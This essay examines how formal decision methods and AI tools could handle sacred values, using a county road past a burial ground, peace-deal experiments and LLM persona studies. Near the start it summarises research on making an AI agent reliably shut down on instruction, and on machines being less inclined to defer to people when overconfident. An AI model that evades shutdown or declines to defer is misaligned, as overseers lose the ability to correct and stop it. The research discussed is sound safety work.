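Non-Archimedean utilities give the same ranking in the form of a sum. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. Mathematicians can also work with numbers that lack it. Let ω be larger than every ordinary number, and let the value of a route be

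V = ω·s + m,

with s and m as before. A detour costing a billion dollars scores ω − 1,000, which is still larger than every ordinary number, while the straight road scores 0. No amount of money adds up to the site, yet the software can go on adding and multiplying.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply such numbers to a different problem, how to make an AI agent shut down when someone tells it to. They show that designers cannot make the agent both useful and sure to stop if it simply adds the value of obeying to the value of finishing its task. They therefore make evading a shutdown instruction infinitely worse than leaving the task unfinished. This priority depends on what the person has said, so if she tells the agent to carry on, it should carry on.

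The county could borrow that condition by giving priority to the families' decision about the site rather than to leaving the soil untouched. The software would then protect the graves as long as the families refused a reburial, and accept one they had agreed to. But Benavoli and colleagues say that such a priority is hard to learn from records of people's choices. An infinite value is also hard to learn this way. If the families turn down 4 million, 11 million and a billion, the record is equally consistent with a price of ten billion and with no price at all, so the designers would have to ask them.

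### Leaving routes unranked

The software could keep the two numbers separate, as Pareto methods do, instead of adding them. The detour is then (1, −11) and the straight road is (0, 0), and the software doesn't rank them because each is better on one count. Theorists call preferences incomplete when they leave some options unranked relative to each other.

The councillors can now see both losses, but they can no longer see the families' refusal. Incompleteness leaves the two routes unranked, while the families are quite sure how they rank them. It better describes a councillor who holds the burial ground sacred and also believes that a straighter road would get dying patients to hospital in time.

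If a system learns from that councillor by making her choose, she may pick the detour on Monday and the road on Friday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the system. An earlier result shows that a machine that can either act or defer to a person has less reason to defer when it is overconfident in its estimate of what the person wants and models that person as irrational. Forced comparisons can therefore make a system less likely to consult people on the choices where it most needs to. The remedy is to let raters answer that they cannot choose.

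Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the effect of letting people answer "I can't decide". They model a person as having several priorities, which may conflict, and each priority ranks all the possible decision rules. A person may be undecided because her priorities conflict, as when she is asked whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand strangers, or because she is indifferent, as when the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. In simulations, forcing an answer made the learned model much worse on some measures and slightly worse on others. Letting the simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even when they did not say which kind of indecision it was. Real people may use the option less carefully, for example to get through a survey faster.

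Their other result applies to the families' complaint that the county moved its last road to spare a golf course. The families want the county to treat different people's losses equally across its decisions. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable, because what they imply for one case depends on what happens in others. They prove that a developer cannot learn the most strongly inseparable priorities from comparisons within single cases, even if the developer suspects that they exist. The county could ask the families about every possible pair of routes for this road and never learn that they want equal treatment. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities directly, partly in their own words, and using the answers to interpret the comparisons.

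The county must still build a road even if it cannot rank the routes, but it can sometimes avoid a trade-off by examining the options in more detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers someone committed to both honesty and compassion who must decide whether to tell a painful truth. Dividing an option into more precise versions may reveal one that is best on both values, so she does not need to assign them weights. "Build a detour" might similarly include a cheap route along a disused railway. According to the paper, only someone certain that no such option exists can rule out finding one in advance, but there is no guarantee of finding one.

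### Comparing unlike things

The models so far either rank two routes or leave them unranked. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that leaving them unranked is rarely necessary, because people can compare very different things once they have a covering value, the respect in which they are comparing them. Nobody can say whether the number 54 or the colour green is tastier, but it makes sense to ask whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Chang explains why by imagining Talentlessi, a terrible composer. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so a sculptor can be more creative than a composer, and comparing Michelangelo with Mozart is difficult but not impossible. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that machines can in principle make such comparisons too.

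The same argument works for the road. If the covering value is how good the route is for the county, then a detour that costs one dollar and saves every grave is clearly better than the straight road, so graves and money are comparable in that respect. This does not answer the families, who can make the comparison but think it wrong to do so. Laitinen and Sahlgren have shown that a machine could compare graves and money, which leaves open whether it should.

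They also warn that differences in value do not follow differences in measurable facts. A machine missing one part may be worthless even if every other part works. Similarly, the compromise route scores 0.4 because it spares 40% of the graves, but to the families a road through any part of the burial ground may desecrate all of it. Or the site may matter mainly for its few oldest graves, in which case the harm depends mostly on whether those are among the 40% spared. Lexical priority and ω cannot correct a wrong score, because they only determine how much the score s counts.

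Chang would add parity as a fourth possible result of a comparison, beside better, worse and equal. Laitinen and Sahlgren think this would stop machines from reporting precision that does not exist, but would also have drawbacks. In Chang's dessert example, the sorbet is on a par with both the plain pie and the pie with cream, even though the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. Unlike equality, then, parity does not carry over from one pair to the next. A developer would therefore need data about pairs, and a list of 100 desserts contains 4,950 pairs.

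Wang's ensemble of models is a less demanding way to get a similar result. It can reproduce parity, which a single score per option cannot, because it gives each option several scores. Suppose one model scores a plain pie 7, the pie with cream 7.5 and a sorbet 5, while another scores them 5, 5.5 and 7. Both models rank the pie with cream above the plain pie, but the first ranks both pies above the sorbet and the second ranks them below it. If the system treats agreement between the models as a ranking and disagreement as a hard choice, it reproduces the judgements in the example.

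In the road example, suppose three models value the burial site at 5, 10 and 40 million dollars. If the detour costs one dollar, or even 4 million, all three recommend it, so the ensemble identifies an easy choice that a pairwise comparison would leave unranked. If the detour costs 11 million, their recommendations differ and the system reports a hard choice. If it costs 50 million, all three recommend building the road through the graves.

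An ensemble like this one still trades away the site, but at a higher price. If the county adds a fourth model that gives the site lexical priority, the ensemble can never agree on the straight road, and a person must decide on every detour costing more than 5 million. That seems close to what the families could reasonably ask of software. But the result depends entirely on who picks the models. Wang suggests slightly different weights, and if the models priced the site between 9 and 11 million, they would report a hard choice only for detours costing between those amounts. Models may also disagree because they had too little training data, and the system would then report a lack of data as a moral dilemma.

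### Handing the choice to a person

Goodman concludes that hard choices set a limit to AI, but Chang proposes redesigning it in *Human in the Loop!*. She argues that machines already make choices for people, so they should detect when two options are on a par and bring in a person. She separates these hard choices from uncertainty. A machine may toss a coin when it lacks information about which option is better, when the options cannot be compared, or when a word in its instructions is vague, but the relation between options that are on a par does not permit a toss.

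The person adds a commitment. Cheng reports in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* that Chang, in a February 2025 talk, contrasted committing to an option with drifting into it without standing behind it. A machine might predict the commitment perfectly, but if nobody actually made it, the machine's values would differ from the person's. Speaking to the student newspaper Cherwell in 2026 (*Ruth Chang*), she compared a machine that forces a ranking to parents who choose their child's career, which may be a perfectly good choice but is not one the child has made.

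Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang with a robotics researcher, to build simplified "toy" versions of the model. In hiring, the software would rank candidates, report a hard choice when two were on a par, and ask the hiring committee which values matter most. The answer would decide the case and change how the software ranks later candidates. The team is also making an app that uses a language model to guide someone through a personal choice.

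A county could use such a system. The software would report that the detour and the straight road were on a par, the council would debate and commit itself to honouring the dead, and later plans would reflect that commitment. Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that this would end the difficulty. Once a programmed commitment ranks one option above another, the software no longer classifies that choice as hard, but a somewhat better version of the losing option creates a new hard case. They also ask whose commitment it is. Designers who settle a question in advance may lack the authority to do so, just as someone who isn't the chair lacks the authority to run a meeting. And a robot that calls its user at every hard choice is not very autonomous. Spizzirri similarly objects that asking a person each time does not scale.

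A county builds few roads, so scale is a minor objection in this case. Authority is a bigger one, because in Chang's examples a person chooses a life and a committee chooses for its own firm, whereas the council would be making a commitment about other people's ancestors.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, thinks AI can help people form a commitment, but that its help does not settle which option is rational when the values of the options leave that open. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, questions whether a person should always decide. He argues that because moral choices are often tragic, it is sometimes good when a machine's decision leaves nobody clearly responsible. A doctor with one liver and two dying boys might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. The families would have reason to object if the county left its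 decision to one, since part of their complaint is that nobody at the county has answered for how it treats them.

### One-in-a-million risks

Lexical priority looks less attractive when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two detours both avoid the burial ground. One passes a little closer, and engineers estimate a one-in-a-million chance that its drainage will damage the graves. The other carries no such risk but costs 500 million dollars more. The lexical rule puts maximizing the expected share of surviving graves ahead of everything else, so it selects the second detour, however much more it costs. Since almost any two routes differ slightly in risk, cost would hardly ever affect the choice.

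Non-Archimedean utilities have the same problem, because a millionth of ω is still larger than every ordinary number. No adjustment to the formula removes it. A system that multiplies values by probabilities in the usual way and values the site at W will pay up to p × W to remove a risk of size p. If the county declines to spend $5 million to remove a one-in-a-million risk, W can be at most $5 million divided by one millionth, or $5 trillion, so the site has a price. A designer therefore cannot combine the usual treatment of risk with both a limit on spending against tiny risks and a site without a price.

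Most people would drop the usual treatment of risk. One way is to ignore small differences, say those below 1 in 10,000, but this can send the software round in a circle:

| Route | Risk to the graves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | $30 million |
| B | 0.6 in 10,000 | $20 million |
| C | 1.2 in 10,000 | $10 million |

B beats A because it is cheaper and the difference in risk is too small to count. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because the difference in risk between those two is large enough to count.

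A fixed threshold avoids the circularity. The software treats every risk below 1 in 10,000 as safe and picks the cheapest safe route. This is the idea behind the thresholded ordering that Tercan and Prabhu study. The county then spends nothing to avoid a risk just under the threshold, but any amount to avoid one just over it. Small risks also add up. A hundred projects, each with a risk of 0.9 in 10,000, together have about a 0.9% chance of damaging the graves, even though the software treated each one as safe.

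The county could instead apply the rule only to what it does on purpose. It would never deliberately build over the graves, and would treat accidents as an ordinary matter of care and expense. This is probably closest to how people hold such values. A judge who would never knowingly jail an innocent person still works in a court that sometimes convicts one by mistake. But software needs a definition of deliberate harm, and it is hard to classify building a road with a 30% chance of collapsing into the graves as either risking an accident or deciding to destroy them.

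### Two sacred values, and who names them

Suppose every possible route runs through either the burial ground or a chapel that another congregation holds sacred. If protecting each site is a hard constraint, the software cannot choose any route. Lexical priority requires ranking the sites, and the lower-ranked site then has no protection when the two conflict. Giving both sites infinite value does not help, because the software must then compare the two infinite values, and the ratio between them is again an exchange rate.

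A designer can combine the rules. The software looks first at the sacred values alone. If one route is at least as good on all of them and better on one, it wins at any cost. If each route is better on a different sacred value, the choice goes to people. If the routes are equal on every sacred value, an ordinary weighted sum decides. Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs thus each get their own treatment:

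| Rule | Detour costs $11 million | Detour costs $1 billion | One of two sacred sites must go, at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, site priced at 10 million | Straight road | Straight road | Destroys the site with the lower weight |
| Hard constraint | Detour | Detour | No route |
| Lexical priority | Detour | Detour | Destroys the site ranked second |
| Incomplete preferences | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
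| Three models with prices of 5, 10 and 40 million | Asks people | Straight road | Asks people if the models disagree |
| Combined rule | Detour | Detour | Asks people |

The combined rule is a good answer to the claim that formal methods cannot distinguish the three kinds of trade-off. It still needs a way to deal with small risks. It also needs a list of sacred values, which no formula supplies. Whoever writes that list has the power that used to belong to whoever set the weights. If the golf club puts its course on the list, the course gets the same protection as the graves, and every dispute between them goes to the council. If the county lists only what a whole group holds sacred, it may exclude a site that 46% of the group would never give up.

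### Protecting a value without understanding it

Software can follow the combined rule perfectly while storing nothing about the burial ground except a boundary and the number 1. Sometimes that is enough. A court order to leave the graves alone would work in much the same way, and the families might prefer it to a sensitive account of their beliefs that didn't stop a road from being built there.

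The software's lack of understanding becomes clear when something happens that the designer did not foresee. If the families ask to bury someone there, or to cut down a tree whose roots are breaking the stones, software that forbids all digging would refuse. If the county proposes a motorway one metre outside the boundary, the software would allow it, although the noise would drown out every funeral. The ban on digging uses undisturbed soil as a stand-in for respect. According to Cheng's write-up, Chang considers this kind of substitution a basic mistake in AI design, because a measurable stand-in for a value fails once circumstances change.

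A language model might handle the case of the tree and the motorway better, since it can use the families' reasons as input as well as a boundary. The county could keep using the fixed rule to decide the route and use the model to report cases where following the rule would defeat the rule's purpose. The families would then need a way to correct the model's account of that purpose.

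## The argument that sacred values are less absolute than they sound

The rules that protect the burial ground at any cost are all based on taking the families at their word. Some economists and psychologists would advise the county against that. They regard "not at any price" as itself a simplification, which lets people avoid comparisons that they can make, and do make when pressed. If that is right, a planning tool that weighs graves against money corrects a mistake by restoring detail that the families left out.

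### Why people might prefer a rule to a trade-off

The bluntest version of this argument comes from the negotiation scholar Leigh Thompson, who wrote in 1998 that truly sacred values cannot exist because everyone "has their price" (quoted in Gibson, *Making Sense of the Sacred*). She derived this from the definition of a utility function, the formula economists use to express what a person wants. But a definition cannot show what people are like, and a person can rank options consistently without having a price. They can give one value lexical priority, which means that no gain in other values makup for a loss in that one.

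Sloman, a cognitive scientist, has a better argument, because it is about how people think. Trade-offs are often the hardest part of a decision. Someone buying a house has to decide, without a formula, how much extra commuting each additional foot of floor space is worth. A sacred value removes the problem by supplying a rule. People who don't drink never have to decide whether they have had enough, and vegetarians don't have to weigh the taste of a steak against its cost. People who skip the comparison can also say they are being principled, when they may only be saving themselves trouble. Sloman admits to doing this himself. He wants governments to require electric cars and no longer considers the other material consequences.

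He also describes an experiment by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, who gave students arguments about issues such as gay marriage and gun ownership. Some arguments were absolutist and others were about consequences. The absolutist wording did not change the students' opinions, but it made them more likely to say that an issue was too important for ordinary democratic politics. So some of the absoluteness that a survey records may come from how people have heard an issue discussed.

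The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed Tetlock's hospital experiment in *Automatic Norms*, has since suggested why whole groups might think in this way. He starts from the old idea that a shared view of what is sacred binds a group together. People tend to think about distant things in abstract terms and about near things in detail, and those who look at details soon find that they disagree. He proposes that members of a group therefore look at a sacred thing as if from far away, even when it is in front of them, so that they all see it the same way. At the burial ground, one family might care most about the oldest graves and another about having somewhere to gather, but they don't have to discover this difference as long as everyone says that the ground is sacred.

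Baron is less forgiving in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior*, where he describes many values of this kind as moralistic, meaning that people try to impose them on others regardless of those others' true interests. Such values may flourish in politics because one vote has so little effect on the voter's own life. He thinks these values often accompany false beliefs and can weaken with reflection.

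Together, these points make a serious case for weighing. The families' refusal may come partly from the difficulty of the comparison, the slogans they have heard and the wish to stay united. But Hanson's explanation also gives the county a reason to hesitate. If a shared refusal holds the group together, breaking it up into separate preferences about graves and gathering places could damage the group, and a tool that itemized the site would not count that loss.

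### How far people give way

Baron and Leshner (2000) call sacred values "protected values". An example is the belief that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, they tested how firmly people hold these values. Asking people to think of counterexamples weakened their absolute claims to some extent. People resolved conflicts between two protected values much as they resolved other conflicts, and they were more willing to accept harm to a protected value when the harm was small or improbable. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* concludes from this work that some protected values are exaggerated moral rules, which people state because they have not imagined the exceptions.

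The point about exaggeration seems right, since few people who say "no gain is great enough" have considered a forest that hides the only cure for a plague. But an exception to a rule is different from a price for breaking it. A father who promises never to miss his daughter's school concert would miss it to drive an injured neighbour to hospital, but he would be insulted if someone offered him $200 to stay away. Baron and Leshner's counterexamples show that people's rules have exceptions. A tool that converts those exceptions into an exchange rate between forests and money relies on an assumption that the people in the study may not share.

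Baron's *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that sacred values express absolute rules about actions, not consequences, which is why government agencies that try to find the best overall result have trouble with them. Someone with a rule against felling ancient forest may object about as strongly to losing a small wood as a large one, and may object more to felling trees than to letting the same number die of neglect. A weighted sum that counts surviving trees would not capture either reaction.

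The other evidence for the sceptics is Tetlock's finding that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone reframes it as tragic or routine. The hospital director from his earlier experiment shows how this could work. Refusing a child's operation to save a million dollars sounds monstrous, but if the director says the same million will keep other children alive, he has described a conflict between lives. Economists would add that his second description is more complete, because money spent on one patient is not available for another.

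The county could do the same with the road. It could tell the families that a detour costing $11 million would use up the budget for a new ambulance station. If that is true, the families have learned something important and could reasonably change their minds. If the county would otherwise spend the money on a car park, the new description is a trick. In his summary, Tetlock describes the trade-offs as "rhetorically" reframed, so the wording may change while the deal stays the same. When people give way in such cases, it shows that they can be persuaded, but not that they were willing to trade all along.

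According to a blog post, *Tetlock and Taboo*, Tetlock asked people who opposed markets in organs and babies whether they would still object if the poor received vouchers, if everyone had a high guaranteed income, or if every other method had failed. About 60% still objected. The rest may have objected partly because they thought such markets exploit the poor, and may have stopped objecting once the description addressed that concern.

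The results may also depend on who took part. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod point out that such research commonly relies on American college student volunteers, and they contrast these with random samples of people deeply engaged in a conflict. A settler who imagines giving up the West Bank is imagining the loss of his home, while a student who has never seen an old-growth forest loses nothing by imagining an exception to his rule.

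### Offers of money and offers of recognition

Ginges and colleagues ran their 2007 field experiments partly to answer the claim that sacred values are only "pseudosacred". They asked people about issues from a real conflict on which their lives depended. Among the settlers, 46% would never give up land. Among the Palestinian students, 54% treated both Jerusalem and the right of return as sacred, and over 80% of the refugees treated the right of return as sacred.

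Each participant read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version asked for a painful compromise in exchange for peace. Another added a material benefit, and the last added a concession by the other side over something that it held sacred. Each group took part in two experiments, one of which used these deals:

| Group | Basic deal | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
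|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to the right of return |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians recognize the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognizes the Palestinians' right to a state and apologizes for the wrongs done to them |
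| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The symbolic concessions were well chosen. In the settlers' deal, for example, the Palestinians' renunciation of the right of return makes no practical difference, because Israel takes in no refugees in any version. Some versions offered money as the benefit, but one for settlers and one for refugees instead promised a life of peace and prosperity, free from the fear of violence.

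The researchers measured anger and disgust at the deal, and support for violence against it. The material benefit increased both among settlers and students who held the issue sacred, and refugees who held it sacred followed the same pattern. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among those refugees, for example, it roughly halved the odds of reporting joy on hearing of a suicide attack. The concession did not seem to make anyone more confident that the deal would work, so greater hope of peace is unlikely to explain the change.

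One of the weaker results is the fall in settlers' average support for violence after a symbolic concession, which was only borderline significant even on a one-sided test, where significance is easier to reach. The researchers also could not randomly assign whether people held a value sacred, as they did with the deals, so the absolutists may have differed from their neighbours in other ways, such as how far they trusted American promises. The promise of lasting peace is hard to call a low offer, which counts against the explanation that some people got angry because they had a higher price in mind.

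Atran reports similar reactions from leaders. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected any deal without a right of return, and became angry when the interviewers added American aid for rebuilding to the offer. "We do not sell ourselves for any amount," he told them. When they suggested an Israeli apology for 1948 instead, he called it important "as a beginning", but not enough, because Palestinians had lost their houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, asked about Palestinian recognition of Israel, replied that the Palestinians would have to show they meant it and change their textbooks. Atran acknowledges that leaders have reasons to posture in such interviews.

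He also describes people refusing real money. In one experiment, researchers offered people cash to anonymously write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and then burn it, and used refusals to identify sacred values. Sloman cites a comparable test by the political scientist Timothy Ryan, who offered people extra money if they let him donate to a lobby group that opposed their view. Relatively few of those with strong moral convictions accepted. Researchers cannot offer anyone a billion dollars, so these refusals do not rule out that people would accept a large enough sum, but they make it harder to dismiss the survey answers as mere talk.

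### A weighted sum applied to the same conflict

A more recent survey shows how much a tool can achieve by ignoring the distinction between sacred and ordinary values. In the spring of 2022, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank hypothetical peace deals. Each deal either changed or kept the present arrangement on each of eight issues, including settlements, holy sites, prisoners and water, so there were 256 possible deals. The researchers estimated the average weight each side gave to each change and added up the weights, as the county's software does with its routes.

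By this calculation, 55 of the 256 deals were better than the present situation for both sides. The deal with the largest joint gain combined freedom of movement, open access to holy sites, a prisoner release and Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. It left settlement building, jurisdiction, capitals and water as they were. The calculation was useful because negotiators could not easily have found these 55 deals by asking people whether they supported "a two-state solution".

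The result supports the sceptics less than it seems to. Cavatorta and colleagues explicitly assume that people can make trade-offs between the issues, which is what the sceptics want to prove, and they did not analyse holders of sacred values separately. A quarter of the Israelis preferred the present situation to every deal they saw, but an average does not show this. None of the deals included a cash payment, so the survey could not have detected the backfire effect.

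All 55 deals include Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis valued most. A weighted sum could include this symbolic concession because the designers had listed it. Money may work better in other conflicts. Cavatorta and colleagues cite research on Greek and Turkish Cypriots in which direct benefits, such as monetary compensation, increased support for an agreement in both communities.

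### Brain scans in Barcelona

If people with sacred values do not weigh costs, brain scans might show it. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, looked for this in supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, the Al Qaeda-associated militant group that carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. They surveyed 146 men during fieldwork with Barcelona's Pakistani community. Of these, 45 endorsed armed jihad and violence against civilians and said they would take part in or advocate violence themselves. Thirty agreed to a brain scan, and a technical fault left 29 scans to analyse.

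Inside the scanner, each man rated his willingness to fight and die for six values that he held sacred and six that he did not. Their ratings averaged 6.61 on a seven-point scale for the sacred values and 3.8 for the others. The men also answered faster about the sacred values, in 4.7 seconds instead of 5.5, and showed less activity in several brain regions, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, that earlier studies had linked to deliberate control and calculating costs.

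This fits the idea that the men were applying a rule. It fits Sloman's account equally well, because Hamid and colleagues suggest that a sacred value may act as a stored answer that makes a decision easy. Both sides can therefore accept the scans. They disagree about whether the men ought to have calculated, which brain scans cannot settle.

Even the claim that the men did not calculate is an inference. Those brain regions do many things, and quieter activity might only mean that the question was easy. The Zurich students' ratings had the same problem. The sacred values were each man's six most important, while the researchers picked the other six at random, so importance may explain part of the difference. The researchers controlled for emotional intensity, familiarity and how often the men thought about each issue, but they measured these in a follow-up six months later that reached only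 18 men. The study had no comparison group of less radical people, and it recorded only what the men said they would do.

In a second part of the experiment, the researchers showed each man an invented average rating for Barcelona's Pakistani community and presented it as real. For some values, they set this average two points below the man's own rating. The men then lowered their ratings by a similar amount for sacred and ordinary values, although the lower community ratings had angered them more when the value was sacred. Half a year later, the men who took part in the follow-up mostly still held the same values sacred. Seeing the lower community ratings had changed how far the men said they would go for a value, with no sign that they had given the value up.

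### Firm against payment, open to recognition

A large weight and an absolute rule would each have predicted something different from what the 2007 experiments found:

| | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight on the land | Opposition falls slightly | No change |
| Absolute rule | No change | No change |
| People who held the issue sacred | Opposition rose | Opposition fell |

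A bigger weight cannot correct the first prediction, because more money raises a route's value in the county's weighted sum whenever the weight on money is positive. A designer could make that weight negative, but this would imply that the families dislike money itself, rather than money as a reason for giving up the graves.

The absolute rule does somewhat better than the table suggests. Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, and people may become less angry at a deal they would still reject. A rule that predicts only refusal could therefore be correct in every version of the experiment. It would still miss the difference between a refusal that leads to talks and one that leads to violence, as well as the exceptions Baron and Leshner's participants found when asked.

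Offers of money do not always offend. According to Atran, senior Hamas figures indicated that the right of return could remain non-negotiable in principle and still allow a practical settlement. They wanted a sincere apology, the return of a token number of refugees, and *diya*, a traditional payment to victims or their heirs. So a movement whose deputy chairman would not sell "for any amount" was prepared to discuss compensation if it came as an acknowledgement of a wrong. Similarly, the families at the burial ground might see $2 million as an insult if it were offered before they had agreed to anything, but as a decent contribution to a reburial they had chosen themselves.

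A faithful record of what the families hold sacred would therefore state that they refuse payment for their consent and describe which acts might change their position, who would have to perform them, and what a payment would mean at each stage. Software can store all of this, and a designer could write it into a formula with separate terms for an apology and an insulting offer, but the designer would have to learn it from the families. The research on counterexamples also supports consulting them. If reflection makes some sacred values less absolute, the county has a reason to ask the families about hard cases, but not to assume that they would have given way.

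Sloman, by contrast, advises discussing consequences instead of principles. People who disagree about carrying concealed weapons mostly agree that they want fewer murders and suicides, so they can argue about which policy would reduce both. He also accepts that a good citizen needs some sacred values, such as not harming others. His approach suits disputes in which both sides want the same results. It suits the burial ground dispute less well, because for the families, disturbing the graves is itself the harm.

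Planners could misuse apologies. An apology is easy to make and may reduce opposition, so software that simply added it to the list of options would recommend one for every road. Sloman says that an effective apology spells out what the other person lost and why it mattered to them, and Netanyahu, in his remark about textbooks, demanded proof. The families would probably judge the county's apology by where the county built the next road.

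## The argument that a model cannot speak for a group

Suppose the county agrees to hear from the families before it chooses a route, but consulting them would take three months. To save time, a planner asks a language model to answer as a descendant of the people in the burial ground, and gets a fluent answer within a minute. Critics would object that the model may get the families' views wrong, and that it has no right to speak for them even if it gets their views right.

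### What members know and who may speak for them

The worry about accuracy comes from standpoint epistemology, a theory of knowledge that feminist philosophers and sociologists adapted from Marxist ideas about the working class. It starts from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* calls situated knowledge, the idea that what people know reflects their position and perspective. Standpoint theorists add what Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, call an inversion thesis, which holds that people who are discounted as knowers because they are marginalized or oppressed may understand social relations better than the people who discount them. A night cleaner, for instance, has to know the habits of the managers whose offices she cleans, while they can do their jobs without knowing hers. The families may likewise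 know more than the planners about how the county treats objections, because they have made so many.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, marginal social positions "can become" sites of better knowledge. Belonging to a group therefore gives someone the chance to learn certain things but doesn't make her right about them. Outsiders who listen can learn them too. A model trained on enough of the families' own words might describe their views well, but standpoint epistemology gives the county a reason to expect mistakes in any description that the families haven't checked.

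The objection about authority is moral. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for others, especially those who are unlike the speaker or less privileged, and by what criteria. The history of disability illustrates the problem. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out that relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people, and may advocate for medical treatment while neglecting autistic people's own preference for accommodations and less stigma.

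Some statements also lose their force when a non-member makes them. If one of the families tells the county "we still tend those graves", that is testimony, but the same statement from a model is hearsay. The speaker matters even more for "We would accept a reburial", which gives consent if it comes from someone the families have chosen but only predicts their consent if it comes from a model. A county that moved the graves because of that prediction would have moved them without permission. Likewise, a model can predict that the families would accept an apology, but it cannot accept one for them.

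### A comparison with insiders and outsiders

Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also ran the main experiment on accuracy. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers from each model to every question. They ran the models in July and August 2023.

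The researchers asked four types of questions. The first asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. The second asked for political opinions on topics such as immigration, guns and healthcare. The third, which they used only for race and gender, asked people to judge whether messages were offensive or to rewrite gloomy ones positively. The last imitated product testing and brainstorming, where companies use invented personas to get a wider range of ideas.

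To find out whether a model sounded more like members or outsiders, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how far each of the model's answers was from the nearest member's answer and from the nearest outsider's. They also compared average distances, wording and ratings on a five-point scale, which made six measures in all. With four models, that gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about daily life and 48 for the two political questions. The table lists the identities for which most comparisons showed the models to be significantly closer to outsiders:

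| Type of question | Identities that models portrayed more as outsiders do |
|---|---|
| Life as a member of the group | White people (23 of 24), people with impaired vision (18), non-binary people (16) |
| Political opinions | Non-binary people (32 of 48), people with impaired vision (27), Generation Z (27), women (26) |
| Judging or rewriting messages | None |

For White people, the effect largely disappeared on political questions, appearing in 15 of 48 comparisons. Some misportrayals were crude. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might see the issue differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

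Flattening was more widespread, with nearly every model giving less varied answers than group members did for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When asked about being non-binary, models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they".

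The evidence for misportrayal is weaker than a count of 23 out of 24 makes it look, because the six measures all use the same answers and the results are therefore not independent. Members' and outsiders' answers also often did not differ significantly, and in those cases it means little that the model's answers were closer to one than the other. The differences between members and outsiders were clearest for groups such as Black people and Black women, neither of which is in the table.

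Some participants probably used a language model to write their answers. One of the researchers checked eight sets of 100 answers for signs of this. Among people writing about women, the researcher suspected eight of the men and none of the women. Among those writing about non-binary people, the researcher suspected six outsiders and two members. For men and Millennials, who are not in the table, the researcher suspected more members than outsiders. A few machine-written answers from outsiders could make outsiders look more like the models, particularly on measures based on the nearest answer. The numbers are small and based on one person's guesses, and the check did not cover White people or people with impaired vision. A repeat of the study would still need to rule out this effect.

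### Where the errors might come from

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training text. A blind woman who reviews a restaurant online probably doesn't mention that she is blind, so a model learns nothing from her review about how blind people write. Text that does mention blindness is often about blind people and may well be by someone sighted, and a model prompted to speak as a blind person draws on that text. The researchers suggest that this affects White people because they rarely mention their own race, and non-binary people because others discuss them so much. They did not examine the training text, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, misportrayal is a particular risk in the planner's burial ground case, because outsiders such as reporters, archaeologists and the county itself may have written most of what is online about the site.

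They attribute flattening to the training loss, the penalty that a model receives for each wrong guess, because it rewards the likelier text. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 70% of the relevant text objects to moving the graves and 30% accepts it, and the model gives an objection the probability q. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next, so on average it is

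−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. It rises to about 1.39 for a model that assigns a 99% probability to an objection. Training on text alone therefore penalizes a model for ignoring the 30%. The model can still oversimplify the group's views if the people who would accept a reburial rarely write about it, or if the prompt gives too little information to distinguish one kind of member from another.

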